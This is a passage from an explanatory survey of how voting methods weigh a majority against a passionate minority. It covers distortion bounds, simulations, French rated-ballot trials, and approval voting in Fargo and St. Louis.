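| 1 (every preference counts as strong) | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2.41 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.64 |

The threshold for counting a voter as passionate should not be so low that nearly everybody passes it or so high that hardly anybody does. The best threshold is 1 + √2 (about 2.41), which lowers the largest possible ratio from 3 to 1.83. In the example with 51 voters near the midpoint, only the 49 at B have strong preferences, so a method that gives them extra weight elects B. Abramowitz and colleagues show that a threshold of 2 guarantees a ratio of at most 2, even if the method doesn't know which candidate the lukewarm voters prefer.

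In the spatial version of the 60–40 election, a single yes-or-no answer about strength of preference doesn't help B, because A's supporters are three times as close to A as to B and so also count as passionate.

Knowing the exact strength of each voter's preference would reduce the largest possible ratio to √2, or about 1.41, but not to 1. Suppose one voter is 1 mile from A and 2 from B, and another is 3 miles from B and 6 from A. Both prefer their favourite by a factor of 2, but the first has 1 mile at stake and the second has 3. Ratios don't show how one voter's distances compare with another's, so comparing people's feelings remains a problem even when everyone reports them perfectly.

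Information about passion helps less when there are many candidates. With more than two, the yes-or-no method of Abramowitz and colleagues guarantees only 3.35, and Plurality Veto now does better from rankings alone. Abbaszadeh and colleagues study ballots on which voters rank the candidates and mark where their preference is strong. With two candidates, no method using these ballots can guarantee better than 1.83, as before. With ten, their formula puts the limit at about 2.4 even with the best definition of "strong", because several small steps down a ranking can add up to a large difference without any mark.

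If marking is optional, the guarantee stays at 3, since a ballot without marks might come from a lukewarm voter or from a passionate one who didn't bother to mark it. When voters do mark their ballots, ignoring the marks can make the worst-case ratio much larger. In some elections with ten candidates, and with "strong" meaning at least twice as close, a method that ignores the marks has a worst-case ratio at least 2.8 times as large as one that uses them.

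Approval ballots can supply similar information. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) combines rankings with a list of the candidates each voter finds nearly as good as their favourite. If the candidates' positions are also known, this guarantees a ratio of 1 + √2, about 2.41, the best possible with that information. Without the approvals, the guarantee remains 3 even when the positions are known.

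All these improvements depend on honest answers. Abramowitz and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people often reveal their passion by giving up time or money, or unintentionally, as when they respond quickly to a survey. But voters can claim strong feelings on a ballot by ticking a box, which requires no such sacrifice.

### Simulated elections

Worst cases are rare, so researchers study what usually happens by simulating thousands of electorates. They give every voter a utility for every candidate, then compare each method's winner with the utilitarian winner.

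The game theorist Robert Weber made an early calculation in 1977. He assumed a very large electorate in which each voter's utility for each candidate is a random number between 0 and 1. With two candidates, majority rule achieves 81.6% of the gain in total utility that electing the utilitarian winner would bring over a coin toss. In this model, the two principles elect different candidates about 20% of the time. These figures depend on how much strength of feeling varies. If everybody cared equally, the principles would never disagree. If a few people cared far more than most, so that the gaps between voters' utilities for the two candidates followed an exponential distribution, majority rule would achieve 71% of the gain and disagree with total utility 25% of the time.

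Unlike in Pivato's case, a large electorate doesn't remove the disagreement here, because neither candidate has a real advantage and their totals and vote counts differ only by chance. Weber's figures therefore describe contests that are close on both measures, where choosing the wrong candidate does little harm per person.

Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) compares seven methods by what he called social-utility efficiency, which is 100% for a method that always elects the utilitarian winner and 0% for one that picks a candidate at random. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces his later results for five candidates. In a "random society", voters' opinions have no pattern. In his spatial elections, voters' positions on two or four issues follow a bell curve, and the candidates are either as spread out as the voters or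 half as spread out.

| Method | Random society | Spatial, candidates spread out | Spatial, candidates bunched near the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | 64–93% | −1–52% |
| Instant runoff | 82% | 88–98% | 40–82% |
| Approval voting | 90% | 96–98% | 95–98% |
| Condorcet winner, or Borda winner if there is none | 93% | 97–99% | 96–98% |
| Borda count | 95% | 98–99% | 96–99% |

Among elections with a Condorcet winner, that candidate differed from the utilitarian winner in 22% of cases in the random society and in 10% to 20% of cases in the spatial elections. But the Condorcet-based method scored 96% or more in every spatial election. When the two winners differ, they are usually close in total utility.

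The choice between methods matters much more when candidates bunch near the centre. The moderates then split the central voters, and a candidate on the edge can win a plurality vote with the support of everyone on that side. In one of Merrill's settings, plurality did slightly worse than choosing at random. Chamberlin and Cohen found the same pattern in 1978 with four bunched candidates. The Condorcet winner was the candidate closest to the centre 87% of the time, while instant runoff elected that candidate 33% of the time.

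Merrill's figures probably understate how much is lost by ignoring intensity. He normalised every voter's utilities before adding them up, so majority rule is 100% efficient by definition with two candidates. Weber didn't normalise, which is why his figure for two candidates is lower.

Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used survey answers instead of invented utilities. Respondents to American presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984 had rated how warmly they felt towards each candidate on a "feeling thermometer". Approval voting and a Condorcet method chose candidates with very similar average ratings, while plurality did significantly worse. That agrees with the simulations, provided that a given rating means about the same thing to different people.

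Warren Smith, who campaigns for score voting, measures methods by Bayesian regret, the average utility a method loses by not electing the utilitarian winner. Jameson Quinn's voter satisfaction efficiency turns this into a percentage like Merrill's. For example, suppose the utilitarian winner's total utility averages 600, a random candidate's 500 and a method's winner's 590. The method's regret is 10, a tenth of the random candidate's 100, so its efficiency is 90%.

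Smith found score voting had the lowest regret of the methods he compared. Quinn's 2017 simulations used clusters of like-minded voters instead of a single bell curve. Score voting, STAR and a Condorcet method called ranked pairs did best, in an order that depended on the scenario. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 methods in spatial elections. Condorcet methods and the Borda count produced the highest expected utility, and instant runoff and plurality did significantly worse.

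In these studies, plurality does badly and the Condorcet methods do well, even though the Condorcet methods ignore how strongly voters feel. The ranking of the better methods changes from study to study, and the differences between them are small enough to depend on the assumptions about voters.

### Honest and strategic voters

Assumptions about strategy matter as much as assumptions about utility. Score voting is 100% efficient if everyone's scores equal their utilities. If everyone exaggerates to the ends of the scale, it becomes approval voting, which was 90% efficient in Merrill's random society, compared with 93% for the Condorcet-based method and 95% for Borda. In that setting, exaggeration would eliminate the advantage of asking voters how strongly they feel.

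The high scores of the Borda count and Condorcet methods also assume that voters rank the candidates honestly. Accurate Democracy adapts a nine-voter example from Merrill. Four voters rank the candidates A, B, C; four rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B. A wins under both methods.

| Ballots | Borda points for A, B and C | Borda winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is honest | 13, 12, 2 | A | A |
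| B's four supporters rank A last | 9, 12, 6 | B | None |
| A's four supporters also rank B last | 9, 8, 10 | C | C |

If both camps vote strategically to hurt their main rival, they elect C, whom eight of the nine voters like least. That is close to the worst possible result, and it comes from two methods that did very well in simulations with honest voters. It takes a coordinated effort by both camps, and the simulations don't measure how often real voters would try this strategy.

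Strategic voting can also improve the result. Lehtinen found this for plurality. Pivato cites other simulations by Lehtinen in which strategic voting generally raised total utility when groups chose by a series of pairwise votes and people had incomplete information about one another. A simulation that makes every voter strategic in the same simple way can therefore be as misleading as one that makes everyone honest.

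### Comparing two kinds of harm

Every measure so far judges methods by total utility, so the results can't persuade somebody who thinks a majority should win even when the total is lower. If we instead measure how often a method elects the Condorcet winner, Condorcet methods score 100% by definition, just as a method that always maximized total utility would do best on the earlier measures. In Merrill's random society, the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner 85% of the time and approval voting 67%.

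To be fair to both principles, Nitzan and Nitzan measure how badly each method violates the principle it neglects. They compare majority rule with the Borda count, using Borda points to represent intensity, and look only at pairs of candidates that the two methods rank in opposite orders. They define the harm of majority rule as the Borda-point lead of the candidate who loses the majority vote, divided by that candidate's Borda points. The harm of the Borda count is the difference in size between the majority it overrides and the minority, divided by the size of the majority.

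In one example, three voters rank four candidates from best to worst as y, z, w, x; x, y, z, w; and z, y, w, x. Two of the three prefer w to x, but x has 3 Borda points and w has 2. Majority rule favours w and ignores x's lead of 1 point out of 3, a harm of one-third. The Borda count favours x, which overrides two voters for the sake of one, a harm of one-half, so majority rule does less harm here.

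They then simulated 100,000 electorates for each combination of 3 to 10 candidates and 3 to 10,001 voters. For every combination, majority rule did less harm than the Borda count in most of the cases where the two disagreed. With 10,001 voters, the Borda count did less harm in 41% of disagreements among three candidates and 32% among ten. The two methods often disagreed, putting 17% of pairs in opposite orders with ten candidates and 10,001 voters. But the average difference in harm was tiny in large electorates, at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three candidates and 10,001 voters.

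The two harms aren't easy to compare, because the first depends on how the Borda points are numbered, which is arbitrary. In Smith's electorate, Y has 149 Borda points and X has 102, so the harm of majority rule is 47/149, or 32%. The Borda count overrides 51 voters in favour of 49, a harm of only 2/51, or 4%. If last, second and first place earned 1, 2 and 3 points instead of 0, 1 and 2, every candidate would gain 100 points and the order would stay the same, but the harm of majority rule would fall to 47/249, or 19%. Starting the count higher still would make that harm as small as we liked, so some of majority rule's advantage in the simulations may come from the numbering.

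Nitzan and Nitzan also found that plurality does less harm than majority rule in at least 56% of disagreements. They suggest that a method does better on their measures when its ballots let voters express less. Few supporters of either principle would accept this as a reason to favour plurality, since plurality overrides majorities and ignores nearly everything voters feel about candidates other than their favourite. The comparison also gives the two principles equal importance, so anyone who thinks one matters more would have to weight the harms differently.

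## What have real elections, polls and experiments shown?

Simulations have to assume how strongly voters feel and how they fill in their ballots. French researchers have studied how real voters fill them in by running experiments at presidential elections. According to *Framed Field Experiments* (2010), they began in 2002 with approval voting. After casting their official vote, people go to a second booth and fill in an experimental ballot that has no effect on the result.

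The 2007 trial in Orsay used majority judgment and collected 1,733 valid ballots. The main contenders were Nicolas Sarkozy on the right, Ségolène Royal on the left and François Bayrou in the centre. Balinski and Laraki report that more than a third of voters gave their highest grade to two or more candidates. About 23% graded Bayrou and Royal equally, and 14% graded Sarkozy and Royal equally. In the official runoff between Sarkozy and Royal, a vote from one of those 14% counted as much as a vote from someone who had graded the two at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the 14% may still have preferred one of the two, since a voter can grade two candidates "Good" and still like one more.

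### Who gained and who lost in 2012

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger trial from the first round of the 2012 election. At five polling stations in Strasbourg, Saint-Étienne and the village of Louvigny, 2,340 of the 4,319 people who voted also filled in an experimental ballot. Each participant used approval voting and one form of score voting, with a different scale in each place.

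The volunteers were not typical of French voters. About 41% of those who reported their official vote had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, compared with 33% of all voters at those polling stations and 29% in France. The researchers therefore used only the 1,294 ballots from volunteers who had reported their official vote, and weighted them to match the national result.

| Candidate | Official share | Official rank | Approved by | Approval rank | Rank on 0 to 2 | Rank on −1 to 1 | Rank on 0 to 20 |
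|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 28.6% | 1 | 49.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 27.2% | 2 | 40.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% | 3 | 27.4% | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11.1% | 4 | 39.1% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| François Bayrou | 9.1% | 5 | 39.2% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Hollande came first on every type of ballot, as he did in the official result. Sarkozy and Le Pen, the far-right candidate, lost ground on the score ballots, while Bayrou and the left-wing Mélenchon gained. Baujard and her co-authors call Sarkozy and Le Pen "exclusive" candidates, because people tended either to support them strongly or to reject them. Only 12% of people who had not voted for Le Pen approved of her, compared with 33% for Bayrou.

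Le Pen had a passionate minority behind her but did worse on rated ballots, which also counted her opponents' strong feelings. About half of all participants gave her a grade from the bottom third of the scale. Many of her opponents were passionate, whereas B's opponents in the 60–40 election are lukewarm.

The trial can't show what would happen if France adopted one of these methods. Baujard and her co-authors point out that the official system shaped which candidates ran and what they proposed, and a different ballot would reward different campaigns.

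### Hollande, Sarkozy and Bayrou

An OpinionWay poll just before the same election asked 993 people to grade the candidates on a seven-step scale from Outstanding to To Reject. Balinski and Laraki analyse 737 of the ballots, chosen so that the respondents' first-round votes closely matched the official result. In the last column of the table, the grades are worth from 6 points for Outstanding down to 0 for To Reject.

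| Candidate | First-round vote | Outstanding or Excellent | To Reject | Rank under majority judgment | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.7% | 28.6% | 14.2% | 1 | 3.0 |
| Sarkozy | 27.3% | 22.0% | 31.8% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Le Pen | 17.9% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 8 | 1.7 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 2 | 2.8 |

Hollande's grades dominate Sarkozy's, so he would score higher on any scale that gives more points for better grades. He also won the head-to-head vote by 51.6% to 48.4%, in the poll and in the real runoff. Counting voters and counting intensity therefore produced the same winner, and the domination paradox did not occur.

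The comparison between Hollande and Bayrou is closer to the conflict between a lukewarm majority and a passionate minority. Hollande had more than twice as many top grades as Bayrou, but also more rejections. Baujard and her co-authors think Bayrou was probably the Condorcet winner in 2012. If so, most voters preferred him to Hollande. Every type of rated ballot in the trial and the poll still put Hollande first, partly because his supporters were more enthusiastic. But Bayrou was far from being the first choice of a majority, and the official two-round election also chose Hollande.

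The poll also shows that a small change in grades can move a candidate several places under majority judgment. Le Pen's majority grade was Poor, with 46.1% of voters grading her higher and 47.6% lower. If 1.6% of voters had graded her Poor instead of To Reject, more voters would have graded her above Poor than below it, and she would have moved from eighth place to fifth. Her average on the 6-point scale would have risen by less than 0.02.

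Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, used a representative survey and another polling-station trial to compare the official method with approval voting, score voting and majority judgment. They found the same winner under all four. In the survey, two of the three alternatives also ranked the candidates in fairly close to the official order, unlike in earlier trials. They suggest that French voters' view of the candidates has changed. So the reshuffling seen in 2012 may have depended on who was running as much as on the ballot.

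### Did voters exaggerate?

Few French voters used only the ends of the scale, although theory predicts that strategic voters will. In the 2012 trial, 2% to 6% of voters, depending on the scale, gave one candidate the top score and everyone else the bottom score.

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, studied this more closely at the 2017 election. They randomly assigned different scales to voters at the same polling stations, so differences between towns could not explain differences in the answers. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, where they collected 661 usable ballots, each voter used approval voting and a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

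| How people used the scale | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the highest and lowest scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Gave only those scores to the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used the full range, from lowest to highest | 83.5% | 65.0% |

About a third of the people with the longer scale didn't give anybody a 5. A voter who gives her favourite 3 and everyone else 0 has three-fifths of the influence she could have had. Baujard and her co-authors think this undermines the principle that every vote should count equally. They also quote Sylvain Spinelli, the leader of a French association that promotes score voting, who welcomes the lower scores as a way of "abstaining just a bit".

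A voter who gives her favourite 3 out of 5 may not mind much who wins, in which case a utilitarian would want her to have less influence. But she may be a strict grader who dislikes all the candidates and badly wants to keep the worst one out. In that case she has lost influence by grading the candidates on merit instead of using the whole scale. The ballots don't distinguish between these two kinds of voter.

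The length of the scale made little difference to the major candidates' average scores. Allowing negative scores had a larger and unexpected effect. In Strasbourg, where 1,016 people took part, obscure candidates did relatively better when the scale started at −1 instead of 0, because voters who didn't approve of them were reluctant to give them negative scores. Voters were willing to give negative scores to Le Pen and the conservative François Fillon.

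Le Pen and Fillon were polarising in the Strasbourg ballots because voters who did not approve of them rejected them so strongly. Voters who did approve of them were no more likely to give them the top score than supporters of the popular major candidates were to give it to theirs.

In *Not-so-strategic voters*, Baujard and Lebon (2022) found that insincere strategic votes made up less than 7% of those cast in the 2017 data. When voters had to choose between expressing their opinion and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to express their opinion. This is good evidence that many people like to grade honestly when nothing is at stake. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon expect that strategic voting would increase if a country adopted such a ballot, because parties and the press would explain how to use it.

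### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Two American cities have used approval voting in public elections, where parties and candidates did have something at stake. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it by ballot initiative in 2018, after candidates had won seats on the city commission with small shares of the vote. St. Louis, Missouri, followed in November 2020 with 68% support, according to Electowiki's *STL Approves*. St. Louis uses approval voting only in the primary, and the two candidates with the most approvals meet in a runoff a month later.

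approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) reports that Timothy Mahoney won the city's 2022 mayoral election without a runoff, with approvals from 64.6% of 15,090 voters. The next candidate had 32.1%.

Unlike Fargo's elections, the St. Louis runoffs show which finalist the majority preferred. In 2021 Tishaura Jones led Cara Spencer in the primary by 57.0% to 46.4%, as approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) reports, and won the runoff by 52% to 48%. The same two candidates reached the runoff in 2025. Spencer led that primary by 68% to 33%, and Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025 (March 4 top two primary)* gives the runoff result as 64.1% to 35.8% for Spencer.

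In both years, the candidate with the most approvals also won the majority vote in the runoff. Spencer's 2025 win was predictable from the approval ballots. According to the figures in approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), about 20,700 people approved Spencer but not Jones, and about 8,500 approved Jones but not Spencer. Of the ballots that distinguished between the two, 71% favoured Spencer. Her smaller share in the runoff may reflect a different electorate, since about 35,000 people voted in March and about 50,000 in April.

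### How many candidates do people approve?

FairVote predicted that people would mostly approve a single candidate, and its *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice* supports this with votes from before Fargo's reform. The Independent Party of Oregon reported that more than 70% of the 1,549 voters in its 2016 online presidential primary approved only one candidate. An Independent Voter Network poll that year drew nearly 32,000 responses.

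| Vote | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Approved only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trial, 2012 | 10 | 2.6 | 25% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 8 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 1.4 | 67% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 1.2 | Not reported |
| Independent Party of Oregon, 2016 | 7 and "none of the above" | 1.4 | Over 70% |
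| Independent Voter Network poll, 2016 | 4 | 1.25 | Not reported |

The public elections look much more like FairVote's examples than like the French trial. Having fewer candidates can't be the only reason, because Fargo had eight and its voters still approved an average of 1.6. St. Louis voters even had a reason to approve two candidates, since two advanced to the runoff.

An approval ballot doesn't show why a voter approved only one candidate. The voter may have feared helping a rival, as FairVote believes, or may have liked only that candidate. FairVote points out that the same Oregon voters approved nearly four of five proposals on government transparency on the same kind of ballot, so they evidently understood that they could mark several. But the proposals didn't compete with one another, and all five were popular.

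In the Oregon primary, about 76% of Donald Trump's supporters approved nobody else, compared with 40% of Bernie Sanders's supporters. Trump's share was the highest of the three leading groups. Sanders beat Trump by 488 approvals to 469, although FairVote thinks Sanders would easily have won head to head. Trump's committed supporters came close to winning because many supporters of other candidates did not also approve Sanders. FairVote notes that 24 people approved both men. If 19 of them had preferred Trump and approved only him, the two would have tied.

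In the Independent Voter Network poll, approval voting reversed the order of the leaders. Respondents first named one candidate and then approved as many as they wanted. The Libertarian Gary Johnson led the Green Party's Jill Stein by 35% to 31% on the first question but trailed her by 47% to 49% on the second. Neither was the favourite of a majority, and the answers don't show how much Stein's additional supporters liked her.

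FairVote's evidence from Dartmouth College is weaker. Students there elected their president by instant runoff from 2005 to 2010 and by approval voting from 2011 to 2015. The winner's average vote fell from 1,073 to 808, and one president won with just over 30% approval. But the earlier figures come from the final round of instant runoff, where only two candidates are left and the winner nearly always has a majority of the remaining ballots. Approval voting has no such round, and fewer students may also have voted.

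### Has a rated ballot ever overruled a majority's favourite?

There is no documented public election in which a passionate minority's candidate defeated a majority's favourite because voters used a rated ballot. The approval totals show that it did not happen in the mayoral elections above. Under approval voting, approving your favourite can never hurt you, so we can assume that nearly everybody does it. A candidate who is the favourite of more than half the voters must then be approved by more than half. In Fargo in 2022, and in both St. Louis mayoral primaries, only the first-place candidate passed 50%.

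In the 2025 primary for St. Louis comptroller, Donna Baringer had 49.6% approval and Darlene Green 48.0% (approval.vote, *St. Louis, MO Comptroller*, 2025). Nobody passed 50%, so no candidate was a majority's favourite. St. Louis's runoff would also prevent most defeats of a majority's favourite, since such a candidate should win after reaching it.

This record is weak evidence of how often rated ballots would cause the conflict, because few elections have used them and an approval ballot doesn't show how strongly voters feel. Most voters approved only one candidate, so the elections worked much like plurality voting, under which a majority's favourite always wins. Score voting might give different results if voters graded as honestly as the French volunteers did, but no government appears to have used it to elect a mayor or president.

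### Burlington and Alaska

The best-known American cases of a disputed winner come from ranked ballots. In Burlington in 2009, Bob Kiss won an instant-runoff election although most voters preferred Andy Montroll. Alaska used the same method in August 2022 to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either opponent head to head, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. The Democrat Mary Peltola then defeated the Republican Sarah Palin.

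Nobody measured how strongly voters felt in either election, so the results don't show that passionate minorities chose Kiss and Peltola or that lukewarm majorities preferred Montroll and Begich. Kiss and Peltola did have more first-choice support, while Montroll and Begich relied on people who ranked them second. But a voter who ranked Begich second may have liked him almost as much as her favourite, or may only have thought him better than Peltola.

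Begich might have lost under approval voting too. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) considers how many voters would have had to approve a second candidate to change the result. If every voter had approved only their favourite, Peltola would have won, as she would under plurality. Voters in Fargo and St. Louis averaged fewer than two approvals, even when electing or nominating two people, so the paper concludes that Peltola would probably still have won. This assumes that voters in a congressional election would behave like those city voters. Even so, letting people approve several candidates helps a compromise candidate only if they do so.

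### Adoption and repeal

The Center for Election Science notes in its case against instant runoff that Burlington repealed the method shortly after the 2009 election. Voters supported bringing it back in 2021, and the city has since done so, starting with council elections. Dartmouth's alumni used approval voting to elect trustees until 2009, when 81% of those who voted on the question chose to repeal it. FairVote attributes the repeal partly to a belief that tactical voters had an advantage.

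Fargo's system, by contrast, ended because of a state law. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) forbids approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office, and it overrides city charters and ordinances. It passed the House 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8. Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025) reports that Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it, and Reform Fargo, the group that campaigned for approval voting, dates the signing to 16 April. State legislators made this decision, so it isn't evidence that Fargo's voters had turned against the method.

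Josh Boschee won Fargo's next mayoral election, a five-candidate race in June 2026, with 46.7% of the vote, according to Ground News' *State Sen. Josh Boschee Projected Winner in Fargo Mayoral Election* (2026). The candidates' shares add up to about 100%, as they do when each voter picks one candidate, so they don't show whether a majority would have approved of Boschee.

Approval voting survived in St. Louis after Missouri amended its constitution in November 2024 to ban ranked-choice voting and limit people to one vote per office. The amendment exempted cities that already held nonpartisan primaries like St. Louis's, and the city held its approval primary as usual four months later.

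Supporters of STAR voting have had less success. In Oregon, where the campaign for it began, Lane County voters narrowly rejected it in November 2018. Eugene, the county's largest city, rejected it by a wider margin in May 2024. No city had tried STAR before either vote, so the results reflect the campaign and voters' first impressions more than how STAR works.

Graded ballots have been adopted more widely outside elections for office. According to *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023), Paris adopted a form of majority judgment in 2020 for its participatory budget, in which residents choose projects for the city to fund. In 2022, €82 million went to 62 projects. Before the 2017 French presidential election, about 150,000 people took part in LaPrimaire.org, an online contest to nominate an ordinary citizen. Each voter graded five of the 12 candidates on a scale from Excellent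 to Insufficient. Both votes involved lists too long for most people to rank, and neither put a party in power.

### Choosing a rule before the vote

Researchers have also asked whether people would choose a rule that gives weight to strong feelings. Suppose a group knows that each opponent of a proposal would lose twice as much as each supporter would gain. The group could require a two-thirds majority, which would block the proposal whenever the opponents' total losses exceeded the supporters' total gains. This rule accounts for intensity without asking anybody how much they care, but the group has to know in advance which side would feel more strongly.

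In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Dirk Engelmann and Hans Peter Grüner report a laboratory experiment in which participants chose how many votes a proposal should need to pass, then voted on it. Each participant privately knew what the proposal was worth to them. Participants considered the group's total benefit when choosing the rule but mostly voted in their own interest. When gains and losses were lopsided, groups that chose their own rule did better than groups that had to use a simple majority.

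In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Engelmann, Grüner and two colleagues later studied people who chose a voting rule before learning their own stake. Participants knew only the size of the possible gains and losses and how likely each was. On average, they made a proposal harder to pass when a few people stood to lose a lot, and easier when a few stood to gain a lot. Their rules produced a larger total benefit than a simple majority would have, but fell well short of the best possible. Some groups protected the minority too little and others too much.

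These results suggest that many people accept the case for counting intensity when they don't know which side they will be on, but in real politics they usually do know. Once the candidates had declared, A's 60 supporters would have no selfish reason to agree that B needed only 34 votes.

In *Flip a Coin or Vote?* (2022), Timo Hoffmann and Sander Renes let people choose between decision rules, including simple majority voting and a payment system designed to find the option with the largest total benefit. Simple majority performed more reliably than theory predicted, while the payment system lost some of its advantage. Groups often failed to adopt the more efficient rule because some members preferred the alternative. People seemed to judge a rule by its actual earnings rather than its theoretical ones.

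French participants in the polling-station trials have generally liked rated ballots. Baujard and her co-authors report that voters like being able to express themselves and prefer longer scales and scales with negative scores. But these participants had volunteered to try a new ballot, and none of them had seen their candidate win a majority and lose the election.
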